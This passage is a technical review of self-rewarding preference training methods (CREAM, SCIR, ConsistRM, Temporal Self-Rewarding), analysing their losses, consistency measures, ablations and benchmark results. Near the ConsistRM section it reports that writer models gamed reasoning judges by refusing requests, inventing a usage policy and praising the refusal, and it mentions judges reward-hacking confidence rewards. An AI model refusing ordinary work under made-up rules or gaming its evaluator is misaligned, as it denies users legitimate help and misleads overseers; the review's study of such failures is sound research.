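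The comparison with a hand-set C is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues searched over 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and CREAM with its automatic value scored 2.08 points higher than the result of that search after round 2. But CREAM also uses a single C for the whole dataset in each round, and its reported value for round 2 was 0.92, which is almost the same as training with 0.9. A separate search in each round should therefore have come close to matching CREAM. The search may have used one value for both rounds, in which case the benefit comes from changing C between rounds. Alternatively, two nearly identical training runs may differ by a point or more, which would mean that many of the other gaps in the table are not meaningful either.

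Variants with a threshold test more directly whether agreement identifies good labels. They gave hard labels to prompts on which the two checkpoints agreed strongly and soft labels to the rest. If strong agreement meant that a label was right, the hard labels should do no harm. They did none when only prompts with identical rankings received them. When every prompt with a consistency above 0.7 received them, accuracy after round 2 fell to 82.32%, and with a threshold of 0.1 it was 81.34%. The model did better when nearly all labels were soft, including those on which the checkpoints mostly agreed. Using a separate C for each prompt also did worse than using the average, by 1.13 points after round 2, possibly because a single prompt's ranking gives a noisy estimate.

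For the ensembles, Wang and colleagues trained three copies of the model at different learning rates in each round and combined their scores. This takes more compute than keeping one old checkpoint, and it performed worse. The "KL" variant penalizes the squared difference between the two answers' probability ratios, where each ratio divides the current probability by the reference model's. This variant doesn't compare judges, but it still prevented most of the damage on Llama-2, where it finished round 2 at 48.08%, 8 points above the plain loop and 2.43 below CREAM.

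Wang and colleagues also calculated C in round 1 by comparing the current model with the external reward model instead of with M0. Llama-3 averaged 81.58%, about the same as with M0. Llama-2 averaged 50.16%, up from 48.83% with M0, but it had reached 58.86% when the external reward model chose the labels itself. The second judge in CREAM can change only C, so even an excellent one has little influence on what the model learns.

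Only CREAM and the plain loop ran to round 5. The plain loop collapsed mostly in rounds 4 and 5, and nobody tested whether the penalty, the smaller loss or a hand-set C would also have prevented this. The version with the penalty was still improving on Llama-3 when its run ended.

### A first-round consistency rate of 0.39

Wang and colleagues report an average C of 0.39 for CREAM's training samples in round 1. When they compare the successive checkpoints M1 and M2, CREAM scores 0.73 and the plain loop scores 0.39.

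Round 1 is unlikely to have used the 0.73 value. In the instructions Wang and colleagues published with their code, C for that round comes from comparing M1 with M0. CREAM and the plain loop share both models, since the methods only diverge once preference training starts, so C should be the same for both apart from chance differences in the sampled answers. Values as far apart as 0.73 and 0.39 must involve a model trained after the methods diverged, which leaves 0.39 as the only reported figure that fits round 1.

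This still does not reconcile the two tables. The first gives 0.92 for round 2, which should come from comparing M2 with M1, but the second gives 0.73 for that comparison. The second table's 0.92 is for M3 and M2. If the first table's rows are meant to compare those later pairs of models, the 0.92s match, but then its opening value should be 0.73. Either one entry is wrong or the tables were computed from different sets of answers. The code instructions contain no measured values. They also specify five epochs of supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the paper uses three epochs at 10⁻⁶, so following them might produce a different M1 and a different C.

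In the row for M2 and M1, the plain loop has an average Kendall's tau of −0.22 but an average Spearman's coefficient of +0.36. Both measure rank agreement, and they normally have the same sign. Wang and colleagues probably rescaled Spearman's coefficient to run from 0 to 1, as they did with C. Reversing the rescaling changes 0.36 to −0.28. It also changes CREAM's values of 0.77 and 0.95 to 0.54 and 0.90, which are close to its taus of 0.46 and 0.84.

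A C of 0.39 is below the 0.5 that unrelated rankings would average. A plausible reason is the mismatch between M0's and M1's scores in round 1.

Wang and colleagues defend the 0.39 partly by arguing that each checkpoint learns from the previous one's labels and so tends to rank answers similarly. That argument does not apply to round 1, because M1 learned from human-annotated examples, not from M0's labels.

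If training did use a C of 0.39, the reversed pairs had 61% of the weight. Yet accuracy rose by 1.48 points in that round, about twice the plain loop's gain. One reason may be that the training signal was weak. When the model is undecided on a pair, the force on the gap is −0.11, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. The labels may also have been so unreliable that reversing them did little harm. Results from the variant that based C on agreement about both the best and worst answer are consistent with this. Its C was probably even lower, because such agreement is rarer than agreement on a typical pair, but it scored 80.97% after round 1, almost the same as the plain loop.

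When Wang and colleagues multiplied the DPO loss by −0.25, −0.5 or −1, the model could no longer write fluent sentences after one round. A negative multiplier keeps pushing down the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses without limit, and pushes harder the further the gap falls. CREAM's loss has a minimum, even at a C of 0.39, so this failure doesn't carry over to its reversed labels.

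### How accurate the judge was

Wang and colleagues tested the model's judging as well as its answers. They used RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, and a set of self-generated pairs whose correct order they knew. CREAM ranked more pairs correctly than the plain loop on both. No model exceeded 70%, though, and guessing would get 50%. On the self-generated pairs, the plotted accuracies range only from about 51% to 61%. Wang and colleagues call this accuracy unsatisfying. It makes it more believable that the first-round labels were weak, and it is far below the 92% rate at which successive CREAM checkpoints agreed.

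The consistency rate did not closely track progress either. The table shows the reported C for each round next to the change in Llama-3's average accuracy over that round.

| Round | Reported C | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | +1.48 |
| 2 | 0.92 | +1.65 |
| 3 | 0.87 | +0.28 |
| 4 | 0.89 | −0.57 |
| 5 | 0.81 | −0.35 |

Accuracy rose most in the rounds with the lowest and the highest C, and it fell in round 4 although the checkpoints agreed slightly more than in round 3. Five rounds of one model are too few to rule out a connection between C and accuracy gains, and most of the changes are small enough to be noise. Training may also have reused some prompts, since five rounds of about 9,590 pairs come to nearly 48,000, more than twice the 21,000 prompts that Wang and colleagues describe. Reuse could account for some of the agreement in later rounds, because both checkpoints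 would already have trained on similar answers to the same questions.

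## How SCIR requires two judges inside one model to agree

While CREAM compares checkpoints from successive rounds, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards) compares the prompted judge with the implicit reward of the model being trained, both at the same point in training. It trains these two judges to agree and uses a preference pair for DPO only when they do.

### Disagreement on half the pairs

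Zhou and colleagues first ran the plain self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, with the prompted judge choosing the labels. After each round, they counted how often the model's two judges ranked a pair in opposite orders, both for pairs the model had just trained on and for new pairs.

| After round | Disagreement on trained pairs | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00% | 49.53% |
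| 2 | 48.61% | 50.33% |
| 3 | 48.29% | 52.47% |

Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50% of pairs. With about 3,600 pairs in a round, chance alone moves the figure by about 0.8 points, so only the 52.47% clearly differs from 50%. Each pair consisted of the answers the prompted judge scored highest and lowest out of four, so these were not pairs it had scored as close. When two judges disagree on a pair, one of them is wrong, so judges that disagree on half the pairs have an average accuracy of at most 75%.

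Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that, on trained pairs, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the previous round's labels, which an improved prompted judge may be right to contradict. The second is that the prompted judge hasn't improved, because nothing in the plain loop trains it directly.

The first explanation probably accounts for little of the disagreement, since the judge would have to reverse about half its verdicts in a single round at a low learning rate. The second fits better with the Mistral-7B judge's accuracy of only about 50% on RewardBench. A judge that guesses will disagree with any other judge about half the time, however accurate the other one is.

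Some of the disagreement may also come from the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that this reward depends heavily on the particular words in an answer. Training that raises the reward of one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged, or even lower it. Models also give common phrases higher probabilities. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are equally correct but not equally likely. They correct for this by subtracting a measure of how common the answer is. The implicit reward already does something similar when it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so sensitivity to wording seems the more likely cause of disagreement in SCIR.

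### The training procedure

Filtering training data by whether a model agrees with itself predates the self-rewarding loop. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) had a model answer questions and check its answers, then fine-tuned it only on cases where the answer and the check agreed. With Alpaca-30B, this raised the agreement rate from 60% to 93% and made the checking more accurate, without any labelled data. SCIR applies the same filter to preference pairs and adds a loss that changes the judges.

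1. The current model writes four answers to each of 4,000 prompts. Two of the four, picked at random, form a pair with no label.
2. At each training step, the implicit reward gives a probability P that answer 1 is better. This is σ(β [s(1) − s(2)]), with β = 0.1 and the original Mistral-7B as the reference model.
3. The prompted judge gives its own probability, Q. It doesn't write out a verdict. Q is the probability it assigns to the token that would name answer 1 as the winner.
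4. A consistency loss pulls each judge towards the other, provided the other is more than 70% sure.
5. If both judges favour the same answer, that answer becomes "chosen" and the model also trains on the pair with DPO. If they differ, DPO skips the pair.

The plain loop fixes its labels before training starts. SCIR takes them from the current model at each step, so DPO can skip a pair at first and train on it later in the same round.

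The consistency loss is

loss = [P is confident] × (KL(Q‖P) + H(Q)) + [Q is confident] × (KL(P‖Q) + H(P))

Each square bracket equals 1 if that judge gives either answer a probability above 70%, and 0 otherwise. KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the first half of the formula, the training program treats P as a constant (called stopping the gradient), so only Q changes. In the second half, it treats Q as the constant, so only P changes.

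KL is zero whenever the two judges give the same probability, even if both answer 50:50 to everything and so provide no training signal. The entropy H, which is 0.69 at 50:50 and 0 at certainty, penalizes this indecision. SCIR's threshold also helps, since an undecided judge never sets the target. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked inside a model for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, and added a confidence term because 50% for both would also satisfy that condition.

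The entropy term does more than rule out 50:50, though. Writing out the first half of the formula gives

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) = −Q log P − (1 − Q) log(1 − P)

With P constant, the loss is a straight line in Q, so its lowest point is at one end of Q's range. If P is 77%, the loss is lowest when Q is 100%. The loss therefore trains the prompted judge to be certain of the implicit reward's preferred answer, rather than to match the implicit reward's probability. Unlike CREAM's soft labels, SCIR's consistency loss gives training no stopping point short of certainty.

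### Four judge prompts and a length correction

A prompted judge's verdict can depend on the wording of the instructions and on which answer comes first. SCIR uses two sets of instructions, one from AlpacaEval and one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model's answer is better. It runs each set with the answers in both orders and averages the four results to get Q.

SCIR counters the bias towards longer answers by subtracting 0.02 times each answer's length from the prompted judge's score before converting scores into probabilities. If two answers would otherwise tie and one is 50 units longer, the longer one's probability falls to 27%. Zhou and colleagues used this correction only in round 3 for Mistral-7B and round 2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the version already trained to follow instructions.

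### One pair through the loss

Suppose the implicit rewards of two answers are 14 and 2. With β = 0.1, the scaled gap is 1.2, so P = σ(1.2) = 0.77. With the first set of instructions, the prompted judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.52 when it comes second. With the second set, the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.44. The average of these four probabilities is Q = 0.58.

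P is above the threshold and Q is not, so only Q moves. KL(Q‖P) is 0.09 and H(Q) is 0.68, which add up to a consistency loss of 0.77. The loss would fall to 0.54 if Q rose to match P, and to 0.26 if Q rose to 100%.

Both judges favour answer 1, so the pair also goes to DPO. At the first step of a round, the model is still identical to DPO's reference copy, so the DPO loss is 0.69. Zhou and colleagues give the two losses equal weight, which makes the total 1.46.

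Suppose Q had been 0.42. DPO would skip the pair, but the consistency loss, now 0.96, would still push Q up. Once Q passed 0.5, the pair would count as agreed and DPO would start using it. The filter therefore lets in pairs on which the judges agree only because training has just made them agree.

The judges can also be confident in opposite directions, for example with P at 0.90 and Q at 0.20. Each pulls on the other, but the implicit reward (P) pulls harder because it is more confident. If the two probabilities could move independently, Q would leave the confident range first, stop influencing P, and then follow it. SCIR tends to favour the more confident judge, which may not be the more accurate one.

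### Scores over three rounds

The main measure is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B in percent. The external reward model is Skywork-Reward, which its developers trained separately on preference data.

| Method | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, prompted judge | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Plain loop, implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
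| External reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |

SCIR gained 14 points, while the plain loop with a prompted judge ended where it began. SCIR's lead was smaller on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. Its score rose from 5.39 to 6.18, while the external-reward version's rose from 5.41 to 5.80. Scores on general knowledge and grade-school mathematics hardly changed under any method, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the low learning rate and to training prompts that had little to do with those tests.

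The average length of SCIR's answers doubled, from 953 to 1,941, while the plain loop with a prompted judge reached 1,192. Length explains part of SCIR's progress but not most of it. SCIR's win rate rose by 17.9 points, from 5.96% to 23.85%, before correcting for length, and by 14.1 points after.

Mistral-7B-Instruct started out stronger. SCIR raised its length-controlled win rate from 22.06% to 28.81% in the first round and 34.83% in the second, but the third round added almost nothing, ending at 35.02%. The plain loop finished at 24.01%, with longer answers. Under SCIR, answer length grew from 1,576 to 2,161 overall but fell slightly in round 2, when the length correction began.

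Surprisingly, SCIR beat the external reward model by 9 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Skywork-Reward was less reliable on these answers because its training data came from elsewhere. Another possible reason is that AlpacaEval uses one of SCIR's two sets of judging instructions, so SCIR partly trained the model to satisfy the benchmark's criteria. None of the other methods had this advantage, and it may help explain why SCIR's lead was so much smaller on MT-Bench.

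Besides requiring agreement, SCIR differs from the plain loop in how its prompted judge works and was trained. That judge compares two answers directly, while the plain loop's judge scores each answer from 0 to 5. SCIR's judge learned from comparisons in the Open Assistant collection, and the plain loop's judge learned from scores written by Llama-3-70B. Comparing the two methods therefore can't show how much of the gain came from requiring agreement.

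### Removing one part at a time

The ablations come closer to answering this. Zhou and colleagues started with the Mistral-7B model that had scored 18.49% after two full rounds of SCIR, then ran the third round with one part removed.

| Round 3 of SCIR | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24.92 | 1,941 |
| Without the consistency loss | 22.69 | 1,949 |
| Without DPO on agreed pairs | 22.43 | 1,936 |
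| Without multiple judge prompts | 23.84 | 2,039 |
| Without the length correction | 23.44 | 2,083 |
| Without the adaptive reference model | 23.58 | 1,939 |

The adaptive reference model in the last row addresses a smaller inconsistency. The implicit reward measures change since the original Mistral-7B, while ordinary DPO measures change since the start of the round, and the two can rank a pair differently. For each pair, SCIR computes the gap between the chosen and rejected answers under both measures and uses the smaller gap in the DPO loss, so training keeps favoring the chosen answer until it is clearly ahead on both.

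Every part seems to help, but none accounts for most of the gain. The complete method added 6.4 points in round 3, and removing either the consistency loss or DPO still left a gain of about 4. These two parts can partly replace each other because, when the prompted judge sets the target for the implicit reward, the consistency loss raises the probability of one answer relative to the other, much as DPO does. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of a score near 25% is roughly 1.5 points, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise. All the variants also started from a model trained with two rounds of complete SCIR, so the table doesn't show how a version that never had the consistency loss would have done.

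### Agreement as evidence of accuracy

After training with SCIR, the two judges agreed on most pairs, and more often with each round. Zhou and colleagues counted only pairs on which the prompted judge gave the same verdict under all its prompts, which leaves out the pairs that were hardest for it. The consistency loss also trains the judges to agree, so high agreement alone doesn't show that they have become more accurate.

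In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant, can satisfy the consistency and confidence terms of Burns and colleagues' method as well as the truth does. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The method became only 50% accurate at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

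SCIR's loss has the same weakness. If both judges were certain that the longer answer always wins, every pair would pass the filter and the consistency loss would be zero, just as low as if both always picked the better answer. Because the judges share all their weights, a change that biases one can easily bias the other in the same way. The 70% threshold does not filter out errors the model is sure of, which according to *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* are the ones that self-rewarding training tends to reinforce.

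Even separately trained judges make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten language-model judges carried only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. SCIR's judges have more in common than any of these models, and the consistency loss removes differences that made their agreement informative.

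Filtering by agreement can also make a model worse at judging answers. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' approach on newer models, measuring how well a model's own probabilities separated correct answers from incorrect ones on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Qwen-3.5-9B improved from 65.7 to 92.6 on a coding test, but Gemma-2-9b-it fell from 78.2 to 58.7 on an instruction-following test.

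SCIR seems to have moved the two judges towards the right answers, at least on RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues found that verdicts shared by both judges were more accurate than those of either judge alone, both under SCIR and in the plain loop. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of these shared verdicts rose from round to round under SCIR and gradually fell in the plain loop. If SCIR had only been spreading errors from one judge to the other, its shared verdicts should have become less accurate too, as disputed pairs turned into agreed ones.

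How far that carries over to training is less clear. Zhou and colleagues scored each method only on the pairs for which it gave a usable verdict, so the accuracies come from different subsets, whose sizes they do not report. The test pairs also came from outside the loop. On the model's own answers, where SCIR's labels come from, they measured how often the judges agreed but not how often the judges were right.

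## How ConsistRM rewards a judge for agreeing with itself

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2026) trains only a judge, whereas CREAM and SCIR train the model that writes the answers. The judge first writes a critique, which lists two to four criteria and assesses each answer against them, and then states which answer is better. Without using human labels, ConsistRM rewards verdicts that match the judge's usual verdict on the same pair of answers, and critiques that resemble its other critiques of that pair.

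### The two rewards, step by step

The pairs come from HelpSteer3, a collection of answers that people have compared. Each time a pair comes up in training, it goes through the following steps.

1. The current judge assesses the pair eight times. Each assessment ends in a verdict, which counts as −1 for answer 1 and +1 for answer 2.
2. The eight verdicts are averaged with equal weight.
3. The program looks up the labels it gave this pair on earlier passes through the data and averages those too. On the first pass there are none, and the average counts as 0.
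4. The new label is the sign of the two averages added together. If they cancel exactly, the label is 0 and the judge learns nothing from the pair this time.
5. Each assessment earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. An assessment in the wrong format gets −5 instead.
6. A separate embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measures how similar the eight critiques are. Those most like the others earn an extra 0.1, provided their verdicts match the label.

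The label therefore pools repeated samples from the current judge with labels from earlier epochs (passes through the data). All eight samples show the two answers in the same order, so the label never depends on whether a verdict survives a swap. Earlier checkpoints matter only through the labels they left behind, since the program doesn't rerun them. (The paper's formula for the average in step 3 would divide by zero when there is one stored label. Its pseudocode has the correct average.)

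Without steps 3 and 6, this is close to the method that Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied mainly to mathematics in *TTRL*. They used a model's most common answer to a problem as the label and rewarded samples that matched it. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. Wrong answers to a math problem can scatter over many values, but a judge has only two verdicts, so a shared bias can more easily make the wrong one the most common.

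### One comparison through the procedure

Suppose that six of the eight assessments favor answer 2 in the first epoch, so the program stores a label of +1. In the second epoch, only three do. The current average is (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25, the stored average is +1, and the sum is 0.75. The label therefore stays at +1, even though most of the judge's current assessments favor the other answer.

ConsistRM trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each output with others for the same prompt. In its standard form,

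advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of the three matching assessments also earn the critique bonus, the numbers are:

| Assessments | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, with typical critiques | Answer 2 | 1.1 | +1.32 |
| 1, with an unusual critique | Answer 2 | 1.0 | +1.22 |
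| 5 | Answer 1 | −1.0 | −0.77 |

The bonus makes little difference here, but it matters much more when all eight verdicts match the label. Every assessment then earns 1 for its verdict, so the training signal comes entirely from the critique bonus. If four assessments earn the bonus, the standard deviation is just 0.05, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1. An even split between matching and non-matching verdicts would give the same advantages without any bonus.

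### Gains over training on human labels

Liang and colleagues tested the judges on five collections of answer pairs with known preferences, including RewardBench and RM-Bench, both mentioned above. Of the other three, PPE Preference has human votes from Chatbot Arena, RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of task, and JudgeBench has difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The human-label baseline also uses GRPO, but with HelpSteer3's labels instead of the judge's own.

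| Model | Untrained | Human labels | Majority vote (TTRL) | ConsistRM, answer reward only | ConsistRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6 | 69.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 75.6 | – | – | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 57.2 | – | – | 58.8 |

ConsistRM beat training on human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points. The average lead was 1.3 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 1.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on HelpSteer3 did worse than no training, by 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B.

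For Qwen3-4B, nearly all of ConsistRM's lead over human labels comes from JudgeBench, where it led by 5 points. That test has only 350 pairs, so a single score has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Qwen3-8B's largest lead, 2.3 points on PPE Preference, is harder to attribute to chance because that test has about 10,000 pairs. ConsistRM also led on CodePrefBench, a test of preferences between pieces of code, by 4.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.4 for Qwen3-8B.

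Surprisingly, a judge's own labels work better than human ones. The critique reward probably explains much of this, since with the answer reward alone, Qwen3-4B scored only 0.5 points above the human-label baseline and Qwen3-8B scored 0.3 points below it. A fairer comparison would have added the critique reward to the human labels too, but Liang and colleagues don't report one.

Human labels also helped choose the training data. Liang and colleagues removed every pair on which all eight of the untrained model's verdicts matched the human label, which left between 10,340 and 13,236 pairs for the Qwen3 models. Without labels, they couldn't have distinguished the pairs a judge always gets right from those it always gets wrong. The filter probably didn't make voting easier, though, because it raised the share of pairs the judge gets wrong.

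### Old labels are hard to reverse

Once the program has stored a label of +1, the next label cannot be −1. The current average is never below −1, so even a unanimous vote against the old label only brings the sum to 0. The stored labels would then average 0.5, and reversing the label in the following epoch would take at least seven of the eight votes. Training lasts four epochs, so most pairs probably keep their first label or drop out temporarily.

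The ablations on Qwen3-8B suggest that this stickiness is useful.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 73.5 |
| Without the current votes | 72.3 |
| Without the critique reward | 72.2 |
| Without the stored labels | 70.4 |

If the current votes have zero weight, the formula repeats the first label in every epoch, so the judge trains on fixed labels from its untrained version. This still gained 1.4 points over no training. Using only the current votes left the judge slightly worse than the untrained model. Keeping old labels seems to have helped more than updating them, but the results have no error bars, and test-set size alone gives each average a standard error of roughly 0.6 points.

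The version without stored labels also scored 1.3 points below TTRL, which uses neither stored labels nor a critique reward. But adding the critique reward to the full answer reward raised the score by 1.3 points. One possible reason for the difference is that rewarding typical critiques strengthens the most common reasoning, which is harmful when the labels are unstable.

Label accuracy is the paper's most direct measurement of training stability. The judge's labels matched the human labels 80.25% of the time at the start, 87.31% after 160 training steps and 91.50% after 320. At 64 pairs per step, 320 steps is less than two epochs, so few stored labels can have been reversed by then. The rise probably reflects better votes on pairs the judge had not seen, or wrong labels falling to 0 and dropping out of the count.

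Removing the remaining wrong labels barely changed average accuracy, which went from 73.5% to 73.3%. Liang and colleagues point out that only about 9.5% of labels were wrong late in training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers another explanation, from work on mathematics. Randomly flipping up to 30% of correct labels left the direction of training unchanged, because the errors largely canceled out across a batch. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length did change it. A judge's bias towards longer answers would act like such a rule.

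### What the critique reward adds

Liang and colleagues cite *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) for comparing critiques by their embeddings. That paper's method, EVOL-RL, uses the comparison for the opposite purpose. Among samples that all match the majority answer, or all differ from it, EVOL-RL gives more reward to unusual reasoning, because rewarding only the common answer can eliminate alternatives that might later correct it. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 30.0% of one year's AIME problems in 16 attempts. After training on the previous year's problems, it solved 18.5% with TTRL and 42.0% with EVOL-RL.

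Liang and colleagues tested three alternatives to their critique reward on Qwen3-4B. One adds a reward for critiques in the less typical half. The other two replace similarity with the model's confidence in its own words, measured over either the last 128 tokens or the 128 with the lowest confidence.

| Critique reward | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Typical critiques (ConsistRM) | 80.3 | 56.1 |
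| Added reward for unusual critiques | 81.2 | 50.6 |
| Confidence at the end | 80.4 | 50.3 |
| Confidence at the weakest points | 79.8 | 51.2 |
| None | 81.4 | 52.0 |

The advantage of rewarding typical critiques appears only on JudgeBench, the smallest test. On RewardBench, rewarding unusual critiques did slightly better. These mixed results are weak evidence against the approach behind EVOL-RL, and EVOL-RL was designed for solving problems, not for judging. Liang and colleagues attribute the poor results of the confidence rewards to reward hacking, in which the judge learned to sound sure instead of judging well. They infer this from the scores and don't measure it separately.

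The complete method also shortened the judge's output. On RewardBench, its average length was 1,717.1, compared with 1,924.5 after training on human labels.

### Position bias

Liang and colleagues tested whether answer order influenced Qwen3-4B's verdicts (position bias) by counting a RewardBench pair as correct only if the model chose the right answer in both orders.

| Qwen3-4B | One order | Both orders | Difference |
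|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.6 | 69.7 | 8.9 |
| Human labels | 80.0 | 71.4 | 8.6 |
| ConsistRM | 80.3 | 74.2 | 6.1 |

The difference between the two scores is a better sign of position bias than the stricter score alone, which also rises when a judge becomes more accurate. ConsistRM reduced this difference by almost a third, although its rewards don't depend on comparing verdicts across the two answer orders. A judge whose verdict changes from one sample to the next probably also changes its verdict when the answers swap places, so training it to give the same verdict each time may reduce both problems. But if a judge always favors the first answer, all eight samples will agree and ConsistRM will reward the bias.

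*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses position bias directly by rewarding a judge only when it picks the better answer in both orders. The researchers know which answer is better because they construct the pairs. For ordinary requests, the worse answer is a reply to an altered version of the request, and for math problems it is one that reaches the wrong result. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) had already trained a judge on constructed pairs, raising Llama-3-70B's RewardBench score from 75.4% to 88.3%.

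Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, J1 reached 85.7% on RewardBench and 42.0% on JudgeBench, while ConsistRM reached 76.6% and 33.4%. The two methods used different training data and prompts, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. Still, the gap is much larger than any gain ConsistRM made over its own baselines.

### Training a judge without training a writer

ConsistRM covers only the judging half of a self-rewarding loop. The answers in HelpSteer3 stay the same throughout training, and no model learns to write from the judge's verdicts. In a full loop, the answers would change every round and might start to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The results show that a judge can improve by training on its own verdicts for four epochs, but not that a full loop would be stable. Longer training might be a problem even with fixed answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a majority-vote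 method, SRT, that improved and then collapsed in longer runs, though filtering by consistency delayed the collapse.

A judge's score on a fixed test is also a weak predictor of how it will perform when another model trains against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train models that write answers. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more often than judges that didn't, but the two kinds of judge had very different effects on the models trained with them. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges earned rising rewards from those judges while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower.

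The writers trained with the reasoning judges earned high ratings from gpt-oss-120b partly by learning to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then praise the refusal as appropriate. With this strategy, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judged by GPT-4.1. The judges' weights were fixed while the writers trained, so the exploit did not depend on the judges drifting.

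## How Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps old answers as rejected examples

CREAM, SCIR and ConsistRM all try to limit the harm from wrong labels. Temporal Self-Rewarding, which Wang and colleagues (not the CREAM team) published in August 2025, addresses a problem that could arise even if the judge ordered every pair correctly. As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, until the two are so alike that the model learns little from comparing them. The method therefore takes rejected answers from the model as it was before preference training, and chosen answers from a version trained one step ahead.

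To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues ran the plain self-rewarding loop on Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds. GPT-4o-mini, which was not part of the loop, scored the chosen and rejected answers, and the gap between their scores shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two answers also grew more similar.

### Why the gradient might fade

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

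∇loss = −β × (1 − σ(g)) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Here g is the reward gap, and ∇ gives the change in the model's weights that would raise a quantity fastest. The factor 1 − σ(g), which CREAM reduces, scales the update. The square bracket sets the update's direction, and its two terms cancel if the same change in weights would raise the probability of both answers.

Theorem 1 in the paper limits the size of the bracket:

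‖∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)‖ ≤ K × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

Here h(y) is the model's internal representation of an answer y, which is a list of numbers, and K is a finite number that depends on the pair. The proof uses the mean value theorem, which implies that a small change in the representation changes the gradient only slightly if the gradient varies smoothly with the representation. As the two representations converge, the term in brackets approaches zero, and so does the whole gradient.

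The theorem assumes that every answer corresponds to exactly one point in a continuous space. Text is discrete, so this is an idealization. The proof also treats the representations as fixed, although training changes them. K can differ between pairs and rounds, so the theorem doesn't determine how weak the gradient is at the similarities that Wang and colleagues measured.

Temporal Self-Rewarding predicts that paraphrases will have almost the same representation, and so almost the same gradient. If so, training on one answer should raise the probability of its paraphrases about equally, but Razin, Lin and colleagues found in their work on implicit rewards that it often doesn't. A small gradient also doesn't necessarily lead to small updates with an optimizer such as AdamW, so the more likely problem is that noise makes up more of each update.

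By the formula above, a large g weakens the gradient, although an appendix to the paper argues that the new method keeps the gradient strong by keeping g large and positive. Each round also uses the current model as DPO's reference, so g starts at zero under both methods, and any lasting benefit has to come from the bracketed term.

Training on similar pairs can do damage as well as teach too little. DPO only has to widen the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, which it can do while both fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer "No" over "Never", and the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar internal representations prevented this drop.

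### The two phases

Each round uses 5,000 new prompts and a prompted judge that scores on the same five-point scale as the original loop. The first four steps make up phase one.

1. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven answers to a prompt.
2. The current model scores all 14.
3. The current model's best answer becomes "chosen". The SFT model's worst answer becomes "rejected" if it scores below the current model's worst. Otherwise the current model's worst answer takes that place.
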